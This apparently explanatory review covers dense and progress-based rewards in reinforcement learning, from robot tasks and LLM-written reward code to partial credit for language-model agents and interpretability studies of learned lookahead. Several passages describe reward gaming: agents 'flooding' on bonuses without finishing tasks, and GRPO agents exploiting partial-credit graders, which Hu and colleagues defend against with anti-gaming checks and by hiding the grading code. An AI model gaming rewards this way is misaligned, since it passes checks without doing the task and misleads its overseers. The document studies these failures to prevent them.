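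A 2022 experiment by Westenbroek and colleagues comes close to using the perfect potential. They trained policies directly on hardware with a discount factor of 0. In their main example, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the added reward used a value function computed in simulation. When they made that function too inaccurate, they had to raise the discount factor, as the theory of short-horizon learning predicts.

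### Progress judged by a vision-language model

A designer who writes rewards by hand has to start again for each new task. In *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used existing AI models to do this work for household robots that search rooms and pick up objects. Their method, VLLR, has a language model divide each task into subgoals, as LEACL does. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then uses the robot's camera images to estimate how much of the whole task is complete, from 0 to 1.

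The robot's reward is the amount by which this estimate exceeds its previous maximum. The robot can't be rewarded twice for the same progress, so driving in circles earns nothing and the total for an episode is never more than 1. But a single false estimate can spoil the rest of the episode. Yong and colleagues give the sequence 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, in which the 0.9 comes from a brief false detection of the target. The robot would receive 0.8 for progress it hadn't made, and then no reward for real progress until the estimate rose above 0.9. They therefore wait until the episode is over and discard any estimate that is much higher than its neighbours.

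The choice of model also matters. In a test video of a search for a laptop, CLIP's estimates had no clear relation to progress, and Qwen predicted success too early because it misidentified other objects as the laptop. Nova Pro's estimates roughly followed the real progress, so the researchers used that model.

Running a vision-language model at every step would be too slow, so VLLR uses one only for the first 200,000 of 50 million training steps, to train the robot's value function. The robot then learns from the final reward for success and a small bonus for confidence in its own actions. Training the value function first resembles Wiewiora's advice to put a designer's knowledge into the initial values.

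VLLR raised success rates by up to 56 percentage points over the original policy, which had learned only by imitation. Its gain over the best earlier reinforcement learning methods for such policies was at most 5 points on familiar tasks and 10 on new ones. Those methods also trained the policy further but rewarded only final success, so this modest gain is the better measure of what the dense rewards added. The progress estimates mainly helped the robot finish its tasks faster, and the confidence bonus accounted for most of the gain in success rate.

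The imitation-trained policy already completed some of its tasks, so it received the final reward often enough to improve. This may be why final success was enough to learn from. Unlike the robot, the language model also had a description of the whole environment, including its rooms and objects, and some of its apparent foresight about where to go came from this description.

### Reward functions written by language models

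Language models can also write the reward function itself as code. An early example was Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023 for simulated robots. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* explains that Eureka generates hundreds of candidate reward functions, tests them by training in fast parallel simulations, and refines the better ones. The foresight in the final reward therefore comes partly from the language model's general knowledge and partly from the search. Singh and colleagues had relied on search alone for their box-opening agent.

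*When LLM Reward Design Fails* studies what happens when a language model gets only a few attempts at writing a reward function. The model wrote the function from a description of the task, and a standard algorithm then trained an agent with it. For comparison, the study included controls with no shaping and controls with rewards written by people, usually with ten random seeds each. Most tasks, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal, were set in small grid worlds.

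In some of these tasks, agents did worse with the model's first reward than with no shaping. In a small version of the key-and-door task, they succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time without shaping, which left little to improve, and 85.3 per cent with the model's reward. In a grid with lava, the figures were 64.4 and 38.2 per cent, although results there varied widely between seeds. Rewards written by people didn't help in the lava grid either, with a success rate of 63.1 per cent.

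Most of the failures came from two kinds of mistake. In one, which the study calls reward flooding, the agent kept collecting bonuses without completing the task, as the boat did. In the other, the language model misunderstood the information the environment provided, so its code rewarded the wrong thing. A human designer could make either mistake but might notice it after watching a few episodes.

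The researchers therefore let the model revise its code. After a short training run, they gave it the old code and the results, with a warning if, for example, the reward was high but the agent rarely succeeded. In a larger version of the key-and-door task, agents succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time without shaping and 97.6 per cent after up to three rounds of revision. In a task with a locked room off a corridor, revision raised success from 31.2 to 86.7 per cent.

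The feedback doesn't account for all of those gains, because much of the improvement remained when the model received only a general list of common mistakes. When models writing a single reward function received the same list and a full description of the environment, the remaining advantage of revision depended on the task and the model. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Generating four candidates and choosing among them was also competitive with revision.

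In the larger key-and-door task, nearly all the variation in success rates came from which reward function the language model wrote. The standard deviation was 47.5 percentage points between reward functions, but only 0.3 points between training runs with the same function. The method worked less well for simulated running and hopping robots, which already had dense rewards. More of the variation in those tasks came from training itself.

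## Progress rewards for language-model agents on long tasks

Developers now train language models themselves to carry out long tasks on a computer, such as repairing a damaged database or planning a trip with search tools. A program can often check the finished work, so the simplest reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. But a model that never passes learns nothing from this reward.

### When every attempt fails

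Many developers train models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so the group average replaces a learned value function. Training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

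Suppose a model fails a task four times, but a grader can measure how much of the work each attempt completed:

| Attempt | Progress at the end | Advantage, pass-or-fail scoring | Advantage, progress scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.6 | 0 | +0.2 |

The table leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which would turn 0.2 into 1.4 but can't create a difference between four equal scores. The model learns nothing from these attempts under pass-or-fail scoring, while progress scoring makes it more likely to act as in attempt D and less likely to act as in attempt A.

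If a model passes a task with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEV* that this wastes 66 per cent of groups of eight at p = 0.05 and 92 per cent at p = 0.01. A single success helps only a little, because the other seven attempts all get the same negative advantage, whether they nearly finished or did nothing.

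Trainers can discard the uninformative groups and sample new ones, but early in training on long tasks, they would discard most of their data. They can also start with shorter tasks, as in the curricula of chained problems. With a progress reward, they keep the task unchanged and grade the attempts more finely.

### Grading steps by the chance of success

The practice of grading a language model's intermediate work developed largely in mathematics. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had people mark the individual steps of written solutions, then trained a grader, known as a process reward model, to predict these marks. It was better at choosing among finished solutions than a grader trained only on final answers.

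Having people mark each step is expensive, and a correct step may not bring the solution any closer. In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Setlur and colleagues instead rewarded each step for how much it changed the probability of reaching the right answer. They estimated this probability from how often another policy, the prover, succeeded when it continued the solution from various points.

This reward is a difference of potentials. Let Φ(s) be the prover's probability of success from state s. With γ = 1, the potential-based reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the change in that probability. At the end of an attempt, Φ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so the rewards add up to the result minus the starting probability. Adding them to a pass-or-fail reward only rescales the objective and shifts it by a constant, so the best policy stays the same even though the final potential isn't always zero.

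If the prover in the corridor moves at random, each step to the right earns 1/6, close to the 0.15 it earned under RUDDER. An expert would be a worse prover because it reaches the prize from every state. Steps in either direction along the corridor would earn 0, and only leaving by the door would earn a negative reward. A prover that always fails would give no information.

When every attempt in a group fails, these rewards add up to the same total for each attempt, because each started with the same probability of success and ended at zero. They can then help only if training credits each step separately. But a grader that measures completed work can also distinguish failed attempts by their totals, as in the four-attempt example.

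DeepSeek-R1 (2025), which describes a reasoning model, decided against learned step graders. It found that steps in general reasoning were hard to define and that their correctness was hard to judge automatically. It also expected the model to exploit a learned grader, and the grader would then need retraining. For reasoning problems, it mainly rewarded correct final answers. Several projects in 2026 returned to intermediate credit for longer tasks, and they judged progress in quite different ways.

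### Partial credit from a hidden answer

Hu and colleagues avoid a learned grader by building each task backwards from its answer. In one task, a program generates a complete, correct set of data about a retailer's customers, products and sales. It writes this data to files, then damages them according to a recorded plan, for example by duplicating records. The agent has to build a clean database from the damaged files. Because the correct result of every stage is on record, a grading program can score the agent's files after each turn. Unlike MONA's overseer, this program doesn't need to forecast anything to judge progress.

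The grader divides the work into checkpoints with weights that add up to 1. The retail task has nine, including the structure of the database, its main tables, the links between them and a summary. A checkpoint's credit can't exceed the credit of any checkpoint it depends on, so correct totals earn nothing if the sales table they depend on is wrong. The potential Φ is the weighted sum of these credits. It is 0 for the untouched files and 1 exactly when a separate pass-or-fail verifier would accept the result.

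An attempt earns 1 if it passes, plus 0.25 times its final potential Φ. The potential term is spread over the turns, with each turn receiving 0.25 times its change in Φ. A passing attempt therefore earns 1.25 in total, and a failed attempt earns at most 0.25.

Potential-based shaping requires Φ to be zero at the end of every attempt, which would cancel all the partial credit and give the four failed attempts equal totals again. Hu and colleagues therefore keep the leftover potential and accept the loss of policy invariance. By contrast, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) kept the classical formula and its guarantee in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, where GPT-4o wrote the progress function for simulated robot arms as code.

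A reward that gives up invariance can favour a policy that passes less often. Suppose one policy passes 10 per cent of the time and completes 90 per cent of the work when it fails. Its average reward is 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.33. A policy that passes 20 per cent of the time but achieves nothing when it fails averages only 0.25. Hu and colleagues prove that this reversal can happen only when the pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. They add that any harm would show in their results, because they report strict pass rates. But 20 points is a wide margin for a model that starts with a pass rate of about 3 per cent.

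Partial credit also gives an agent more to exploit. If every attempt in a group fails, only progress is rewarded, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its small weight of 0.25. Hu and colleagues mention earlier research in which GRPO agents collapsed under these conditions because the added reward was poorly aligned with the task. They respond that their own potential measures exact progress towards a known result. They accept a task only if 14 attempts at gaming it all score 0, and they keep the grading code out of the agent's workspace. The progress grader and the final verifier share no code, so a bug in one doesn't carry over to the other. Still, training can find exploits that nobody thought to include in the 14 attempts.

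### A detour that loses progress first

An agent sometimes has to undo work before it can continue. Suppose its progress is 0.4. It deletes a badly built table, which lowers progress to 0.2, and then builds a better one, which raises progress to 0.7. If the reward is the change in progress, the deletion gets −0.2, so training with γ = 0 discourages it.

Hu and colleagues avoid this by crediting each turn with its own change and all later ones, using γ = 1. The deletion then gets −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 before weighting. They also point out that the total depends only on the final files, not on the route taken to produce them. But if an agent runs out of turns between the deletion and the repair, the attempt keeps the lower score.

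### How much the partial credit added

Hu and colleagues built 1,170 tasks in seven areas of computing and mathematics. The untrained Qwen3.8-27B passed about 3 per cent of them with one attempt at each. They also examined 24 groups of eight attempts at versions of the retail task, half by the untrained model and half by the trained one. Progress varied within every group, but no attempt passed. One attempt by the trained model built the complete database but never submitted it.

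The most useful comparison holds the tasks fixed and varies only the reward. It used a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, trained on 264 of the easier tasks. The test consisted of 18 expert-written tasks from a benchmark called *Agents' Last Exam*, with five attempts at each:

| Training reward | Average score | Tasks solved at least once | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 1 of 18 | none |
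| Pass or fail only | 0.25 | 1 of 18 | 16.7 |
| Pass or fail plus changes in progress, γ = 1 | 0.29 | 2 of 18 | 9.0 |
| Pass or fail plus current progress, γ = 0 | 0.29 | 1 of 18 | 9.7 |

The clearest benefit was that computing time fell by almost half. The training software discards groups whose scores are all equal and samples replacements, and progress scores make such groups rarer. Performance improved slightly, with the average score rising by 0.04 and one more task solved.

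In the last row, each turn earned the current level of progress instead of the change in progress. An agent with a nearly complete database could then earn the same high reward turn after turn without improving anything. Attempts became longer, and more of them ran out of space before the agent submitted its work, but the average score was no worse. Hu and colleagues changed the reward and the discount factor together, so the comparison doesn't show how a myopic learner would do with the change in progress as its reward.

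After training on all 1,170 tasks, the larger model solved five of the 18 test tasks at least once in five attempts, up from three before training. The paper's headline result is that this total matches those of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. But only 16 per cent of the larger model's attempts succeeded, compared with 28 per cent for those two models.

Training also raised the model's single-attempt success rate from 9 to 14 per cent on 22 computing and mathematics tasks from Terminal-Bench 3.0. Claude Opus 5 scored 53 per cent on the same tasks. The training data did not target these tasks, so the gain is some evidence of wider skill. But the gain is measured against the untrained model, so it combines the effects of the progress reward and the new training tasks.

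When Hu and colleagues applied the method to a larger model, GLM-5.3-Flash, its single-attempt success rate on the same 22 tasks rose from 20 to 27 per cent. The share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts rose only from 50 to 55 per cent. The researchers conclude that training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

### Travel plans with fine and coarse grades

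Partial credit matters less when the model already succeeds fairly often. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared four rewards on TravelPlanner, where an agent uses six search tools to write an itinerary. The plan has to obey commonsense rules, such as not inventing hotels, and meet the user's requirements, such as a budget. Another model converts the plan into a standard format, and fixed rules then check it, much as a test suite would.

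The fine reward gives partial scores for the share of rules met, plus points for meeting every rule in a category and a point for full success. The medium reward leaves out the partial scores, and the success-only reward gives 1 for a perfect plan and 0 for anything else. A staged reward starts with the fine version and switches to the success-only version later in training. Wu and colleagues call the fine reward dense, but like the others, it arrives only once, after the agent has finished its plan.

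Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to imitate 1,198 successful attempts by a much stronger model. Those attempts used 9.2 tool calls on average, so the tasks are short compared with many that people now give to agents. The table shows success rates on 1,000 test tasks and average accuracy on seven sets of general-knowledge questions, which the models answered with a Wikipedia search tool. All figures are percentages.

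| Model size and test | Imitation only | Fine | Medium | Success only | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, travel | 6.9 | 33.1 | 30.1 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| 1.5 billion, questions | 11.5 | 24.3 | 25.6 | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| 3 billion, travel | 12.2 | 47.0 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 49.9 |
| 3 billion, questions | 30.7 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 31.6 | 35.0 |
| 7 billion, travel | 19.7 | 62.8 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 57.0 |
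| 7 billion, questions | 41.9 | 36.7 | 42.9 | 38.7 | 41.1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need the staged reward, that larger ones do better with the fine reward, and that success-only feedback is insufficient. Their results support this only weakly. The success-only reward scored 1.1 to 3.3 points below the best reward at every model size. With 1,000 test tasks, the standard error of a success rate near 50 per cent is about 1.6 points, and differences between training runs add further uncertainty.

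The imitation stage probably explains why rewarding success alone worked so well. If all tasks were equally hard, a model that succeeds 19.7 per cent of the time would fail every attempt in 17 per cent of groups of eight. For Hu and colleagues' model, which started with a success rate of about 3 per cent, the figure would be 77 per cent.

Partial credit also didn't make up for training tasks that were too hard. When the 3-billion-parameter model trained only on the hardest queries, it reached 25.9 per cent with the staged reward. With the same number of queries of mixed difficulty, it reached 49.9 per cent.

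Training on travel planning may reduce a model's accuracy on other questions. The 7-billion-parameter model did best on travel with the fine reward, but its accuracy on other questions fell from 41.9 to 36.7 per cent. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the format of the travel task. Accuracy also fell with the success-only reward, to 38.7 per cent, so fine grading can't be the only cause. Doubling the number of training queries for the 3-billion-parameter model to 2,000 had a similar effect, raising success on travel by 0.9 points but lowering accuracy on other questions by 2.8.

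The medium reward kept or improved accuracy on the other questions at every size. Wu and colleagues recommend it as a compromise, though they acknowledge testing only one kind of outside task and no model above 7 billion parameters.

### Subgoals for web agents

TravelPlanner comes with rules for checking a plan, but many tasks on ordinary websites have no such rules. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that web agents most often failed by getting stuck midway, for example by repeating the same clicks. They therefore had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write subgoals for each task. For copying the address of a software project, for instance, the subgoals include opening a menu and selecting the right type of link.

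Their training method is called MiRA. Gemini also checks which subgoals an agent has completed, and these checks are converted into a measure of progress. If a successful attempt at a task with three subgoals completes two of them at steps 2 and 4 and ends at step 9, its progress is 1/3 at step 2, 2/3 at step 4 and 1 at step 9. The steps in between get values along a straight line, such as 0.5 at step 3, so every step between two subgoals gets the same increase, even a useless click. A separate network learns to predict these values, and the agent receives a reward proportional to the change in the prediction. The judgement of progress therefore comes from Gemini and this network.

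Wang and colleagues checked the subgoals against the outcomes of real attempts. Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79 per cent succeeded. But only 60 per cent of successful attempts had completed every subgoal, since agents sometimes found other valid routes. A reward that required the full list would penalise those routes. The share of subgoals completed was a more useful measure. In a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed attempt, the successful one has the higher share about 84 per cent of the time.

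Wang and colleagues also try to keep the subgoals from replacing the real goal. A second network learns only from final success, and the progress labels come only from successful attempts. Their claim that the subgoal rewards therefore don't bias the agent is too strong, because these rewards still enter the advantages that train the policy. The formula also omits the discount factor and doesn't set the potential to zero at the end. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that their method falls outside the classical setting in which the theorem holds.

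MiRA was tested on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on realistic copies of websites. The success rate of Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, rose from 6.4 to 43.0 per cent. Much of this gain came from imitation, which alone raised the rate to 30.9 per cent. The best comparison is with WebRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method that rewards final success and also adapts its tasks to the agent's failures. Starting from the same imitation-trained model, WebRL reached 35.1 per cent. MiRA's advantage of 7.9 points corresponds to about 13 tasks. It was largest on the shopping administration site, at 14.3 points, and zero on the map site.

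Subgoals also helped without training. When Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro keep a checklist of subgoals and review its progress as it worked, its success rate rose from 23.0 to 32.1 per cent.

### Working out credit after a success

An agent can also learn which steps mattered without a list of subgoals or a second model. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, start from a finished attempt. They show the model the successful outcome and calculate how probable each of its earlier actions is in light of that outcome. The theory behind the method compares two probabilities:

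credit ratio = probability of the action given the outcome / probability of the action without it

If knowing the outcome makes an action more likely, the ratio is above 1 and the action gets more credit; if it makes the action less likely, the action gets less. This assessment comes from the policy itself, when it is given the outcome.

In practice, Tan and colleagues divide each action's hindsight score by the average score of all actions in the same attempt, instead of calculating the lower probability. If three actions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their ratios are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, before the method limits extreme values. This took just 8.3 per cent of training time, because the model only has to score text it has already written. But it changes what the ratio measures. An obvious click may be highly probable with or without knowledge of the outcome, so in theory its ratio would be near 1. The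 practical version can give it extra credit because other actions were harder to predict.

The method, HCAPO, adds these step-level scores to GRPO's ordinary advantages, but never uses them to reduce an action's credit in a successful attempt. Tan and colleagues tested it on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They also compared it with GiGPO, which refines credit by using states that several attempts have in common. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three random seeds.

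| Model size and test | GRPO | GiGPO | HCAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, ALFWorld | 72.8 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| 1.5 billion, WebShop | 56.8 | 65.0 | 68.5 |
| 7 billion, ALFWorld | 77.6 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| 7 billion, WebShop | 66.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 |

HCAPO improved considerably on GRPO, but most of its leads over GiGPO were smaller than the variation between seeds. The GRPO and GiGPO figures come from earlier papers that used the same settings. A version of HCAPO that also spread credit to neighbouring steps reached 96.9 per cent on ALFWorld with the larger model. In WebShop, HCAPO agents needed about 5.8 steps per attempt, against 7.8 under GRPO, which suggests they had dropped some unnecessary actions. Tan and colleagues caution that small models may judge their own past actions poorly, and that text containing the outcome differs from what the model normally sees when it acts.

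In these tests, ordinary GRPO already succeeded more than half the time, so there were plenty of successes to examine. The credit ratio multiplies the attempt's final reward, so it has no effect when that reward is 0. The four failed attempts in the earlier example would still have advantages of 0, and the model would need a measure of partial progress, an easier task or a lucky success before hindsight could help.

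## Tests of whether the trained policy itself looks ahead

A finished policy usually acts without receiving any reward. When OpenAI Five played against the public, it received no reward for destroying a tower. Whatever guides such a policy must therefore be in its weights, either as stored responses, like the corridor's table that lists "right" for every state, or as a procedure for lookahead. In the corridor, either one can take the agent to the prize by the same path.

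### Changing a distant consequence

Psychologists have long had the same problem with animals. A rat that presses a lever for food may be expecting the food or pressing out of habit. To find out which, experimenters make the food unappealing while the rat is away from the lever, then put the rat back and see whether it still presses. They give it no food during this test, so it can't learn the new consequences of pressing by experiencing them. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains that an animal with a model of its environment can work out these consequences, while one that has stored only the average reward of each action can't adjust until it experiences them.

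The result can depend on how long the animal has trained. In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain runs both systems side by side and relies on the one whose prediction is less uncertain. According to *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies*, this explains why animals respond to such changes early in training but stop after extensive practice.

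*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version of the test for people. Participants first see two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a different reward. They then see only the later parts of the sequences, with either the two rewards or the two final pictures swapped. Finally, they choose between the two opening pictures, which they haven't seen since the change.

The same can be done in the corridor by blocking the way from state 4 into state 5 and leaving the prize where it is. The agent starts one episode in state 4, where it finds the wall, and the next in state 0. Nothing near state 0 has changed, so the agent will leave by the door only if it connects its first move with what it found four states away. The table compares this with removing the prize, where the agent again discovers the change near the far end.

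| What the agent has stored | First move after the prize is removed | First move after the way is bricked up |
|---|---|---|
| An action for each state | Right | Right |
| A forecast of which states it will reach, and the reward in each | Door | Right |
| A map, which it searches before each move | Door | Door |

The agent in the middle row uses a successor representation, which *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines as the expected discounted number of future visits to each state. In state 0, its forecast for reaching state 5 is 0.656. It multiplies this by the prize of 1 and walks right. When the prize disappears, the product falls to 0 and the agent chooses the door for its 0.1. When only the route changes, the old forecast of 0.656 remains until the agent has walked the corridor again. People seem to have a similar weakness.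 *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites a 2017 study by Momennejad and colleagues in which people had difficulty adjusting to changed routes.

Blocking the route with a wall is therefore the stricter test, but neither passing nor failing it is conclusive. An agent that has no memory and receives only the number of its current state will fail however it was trained, because it has no information about the wall. An agent that sees the whole corridor might pass because it saw many blocked corridors in training and memorized the right responses. Researchers can reduce this doubt by testing the policy on changes it has never seen, or by looking inside the network.

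### Box puzzles without a built-in planner

In the puzzle game *Sokoban*, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 of these puzzles with four boxes each. The network had a memory laid out like the board and processed each observation three times before it moved, but it had no search procedure and no component for predicting the next position.

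The agent earned 10 for solving a puzzle, 1 for each box it pushed onto a target and −1 for each box it pushed off one, and it lost 0.01 per step. The box rewards are a kind of shaping, with the number of boxes on targets as the potential, although the formula omits the discount factor and the potential is not reset to zero at the end of an episode. With γ = 0.97, the discount horizon was 33 steps. A typical solution takes 30 steps, so the reward for solving the puzzle is worth about 4.1 at the start, more than the 1 for a quick first box. The training objective therefore favoured delaying the first box when that was necessary to solve the puzzle.

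The agent solved 99 per cent of new puzzles from the same source. Guez and colleagues then made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of harder puzzles. This raised its success rate by about 5 percentage points, though it received no new information while it waited. A simple table of responses would gain nothing from waiting. However, Guez and colleagues chose to define planning by behaviour, and the gain doesn't show what the network computes during the extra steps.

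Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes to study a similarly trained network of the same type. Linear probes are simple formulas fitted to read one fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would next step onto it and from which side, and another predicted whether the agent would next push a box off it and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes became more accurate when the agent had extra time.

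A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then altered the network's internal activity so that it represented the long route as the plan. The table shows how often, in per cent, the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. The control used random changes of similar size.

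| Layer changed | Agent's own route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Another set of 200 puzzles resembles the bricked-up corridor. One box stands next to a target at the entrance to a passage, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a reward at once but permanently blocks the passage. The agent started one square from the first box and solved none of these puzzles. When it had to stand still for a few steps first, it solved the vast majority. The same weights therefore produced short-sighted or far-sighted choices depending on how much time the network had. Someone who ran only the first version would have concluded that the agent couldn't look ahead.

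Bush and colleagues also give examples in which walls appear or disappear during an episode and the agent forms a suitable new plan without retraining. Among these studies, this comes closest to a revaluation test, but a few examples don't show how often the agent would pass one.

### A network that paces to gain time

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network, again with γ = 0.97. The rewards were the same except that the penalty for each step was 0.1. Their probe predicted the directions of box moves 50 steps in advance with over 90 per cent accuracy. This exceeds the discount horizon of 33 steps, although a reward 50 steps away still kept about 22 per cent of its value.

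They tested their interventions on 24,000 situations from hard puzzles instead of specially built ones. Changing the represented direction of a box changed its actual direction as intended 49 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 82 per cent when they tried every alternative direction and counted a success in any that didn't obviously get the box stuck. Changing the agent's own represented direction worked only 7 per cent of the time, far less often than in Bush and colleagues' puzzles. The network seems to plan mainly in terms of boxes, and the plan strongly influences its behaviour but doesn't fully determine it.

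The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, much as the bicycle circled, but it lost 0.1 reward for every step. Most loops began in the first five steps of a puzzle, when a wrong push does the most damage, and the plan improved about 60 per cent faster per step during loops than at other times. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent stand still for six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early loops disappeared. Training had apparently taught the network to accept a small immediate penalty to gain time to compute.

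The two groups disagree about how the network arrives at its plan. Bush and colleagues think it searches by extending routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, evaluating them and dropping the bad ones. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network assigns values to competing plans, and they think, with low confidence, that it improves a single plan using rules of thumb. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) has since traced the plan to particular parts of the network's memory that each represent moves in one direction, some for the near future and some for later. Under either account, the network looks ahead, because it computes something about moves it has not yet made and acts on the result.

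### A chess network trained one position at a time

The *Sokoban* agents were trained on an objective that reached dozens of steps ahead. The best evidence of look-ahead under a much shorter objective comes from Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and studied the network alone, which takes one position and outputs a probability for every legal move.

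This network learned to imitate the results of searches that an earlier version of the program ran. Its score for a position depended on its answer there and not on anything it did later, so the objective covered only one step, as with γ = 0. The earlier version's search had the role that the overseer's approval has in MONA.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White gives up a knight, a pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate, so the first move makes sense only because of the third. For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered position in which the network preferred a different move. They then copied the network's internal activity for one square from its run on the altered position into its run on the original.

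Copying the activity for the square where the *third* move would land was unusually harmful. On average, it reduced the odds of the correct first move by as much as a drop in probability from 50 to 13 per cent would. Excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the most sensitive other square gave a drop equivalent to 50 to 37 per cent. A simple probe also identified where the third move would land in 92 per cent of puzzles, compared with 15 per cent for an untrained copy of the network.

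The researchers also found a connection that carries this information back to the first move. It is one of about 1.5 million numbers that control how much the network's representation of one square draws on that of another. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this number to zero lowered the odds of the correct move by at least as much as a drop in its probability from 50 to 18 per cent would.

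Jenner and colleagues chose these puzzles because they are hard to solve by rules of thumb, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also followed only one line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines. How far ahead it looks varies a lot with the position.

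However, lookahead does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles where the network seems to find the solution but lose it before its final answer, and concluded that learned habits override the lookahead. So a network can fail a behavioural test even though it has computed the relevant consequence.

### Language models and the next word

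Training a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, can still favour computing something now that will be useful only later. This is because training adds up the errors over a whole passage, and the model can reuse its work on earlier tokens when it predicts later ones.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a model's computation at one token might help with later ones. In pre-caching, the model computes information at the present token because it will be useful later. In the alternative, "breadcrumbs", the information that helps with the present token happens to help with later ones too. To separate the two, Wu, Morris and Levine trained some models myopically, so that training could not use errors on later tokens to adjust the computation at earlier ones. If pre-caching matters, these models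 should perform worse. Ordinary models learned to pre-cache in an artificial task that requires it. On natural language, small models such as GPT-2 performed only slightly worse with myopic training, which favours breadcrumbs. Pre-caching became more important in larger models.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Gemma 2. The researchers trained a simple formula to use the model's internal activity to predict tokens up to five places ahead. The features that looked most like pre-caching contributed less to these predictions than features that served the next token directly. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But the result is an average over ordinary text, where planning may seldom be worthwhile, so it doesn't rule out planning in particular passages.

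Planning does help with rhyme. In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers gave the model a line of verse that ended in "grab it". Features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This is better evidence of planning than a successful rhyme, because the model could have chosen a rhyming last word by luck. But the study's evidence comes from selected examples. The model had also received further training after next-token prediction, so the result doesn't show that next-token training alone produced the planning.

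The kind of text also matters when the objective stays the same. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models on strings from an artificial grammar and on path-finding problems. With the grammar, the computation before each output contained information mainly about the next few tokens. With the path-finding problems, it also contained a good deal of information about later tokens, even in models trained only to predict the next token.

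### What the training signal leaves open

These cases fit together if the need for lookahead comes largely from the variety of the tasks. Suppose the way to the prize in the corridor is open in some episodes and bricked up in others, and the agent sees a picture of the whole corridor. The designer calculates the perfect potential for each version and trains an agent with γ = 0. In state 0, the next rewards are:

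| Corridor | Right | Door |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 | −0.556 |
| Bricked up | −0.019 | 0 |

To maximise even its next reward, the agent now has to take account of a wall at the other end of the corridor. It can memorise the responses to two versions, but with millions of different mazes, and new ones after training, it needs some way to work out the right move from the picture. A perfect dense reward indicates during training whether a move was good, but the finished policy has to find good moves in new mazes without it.

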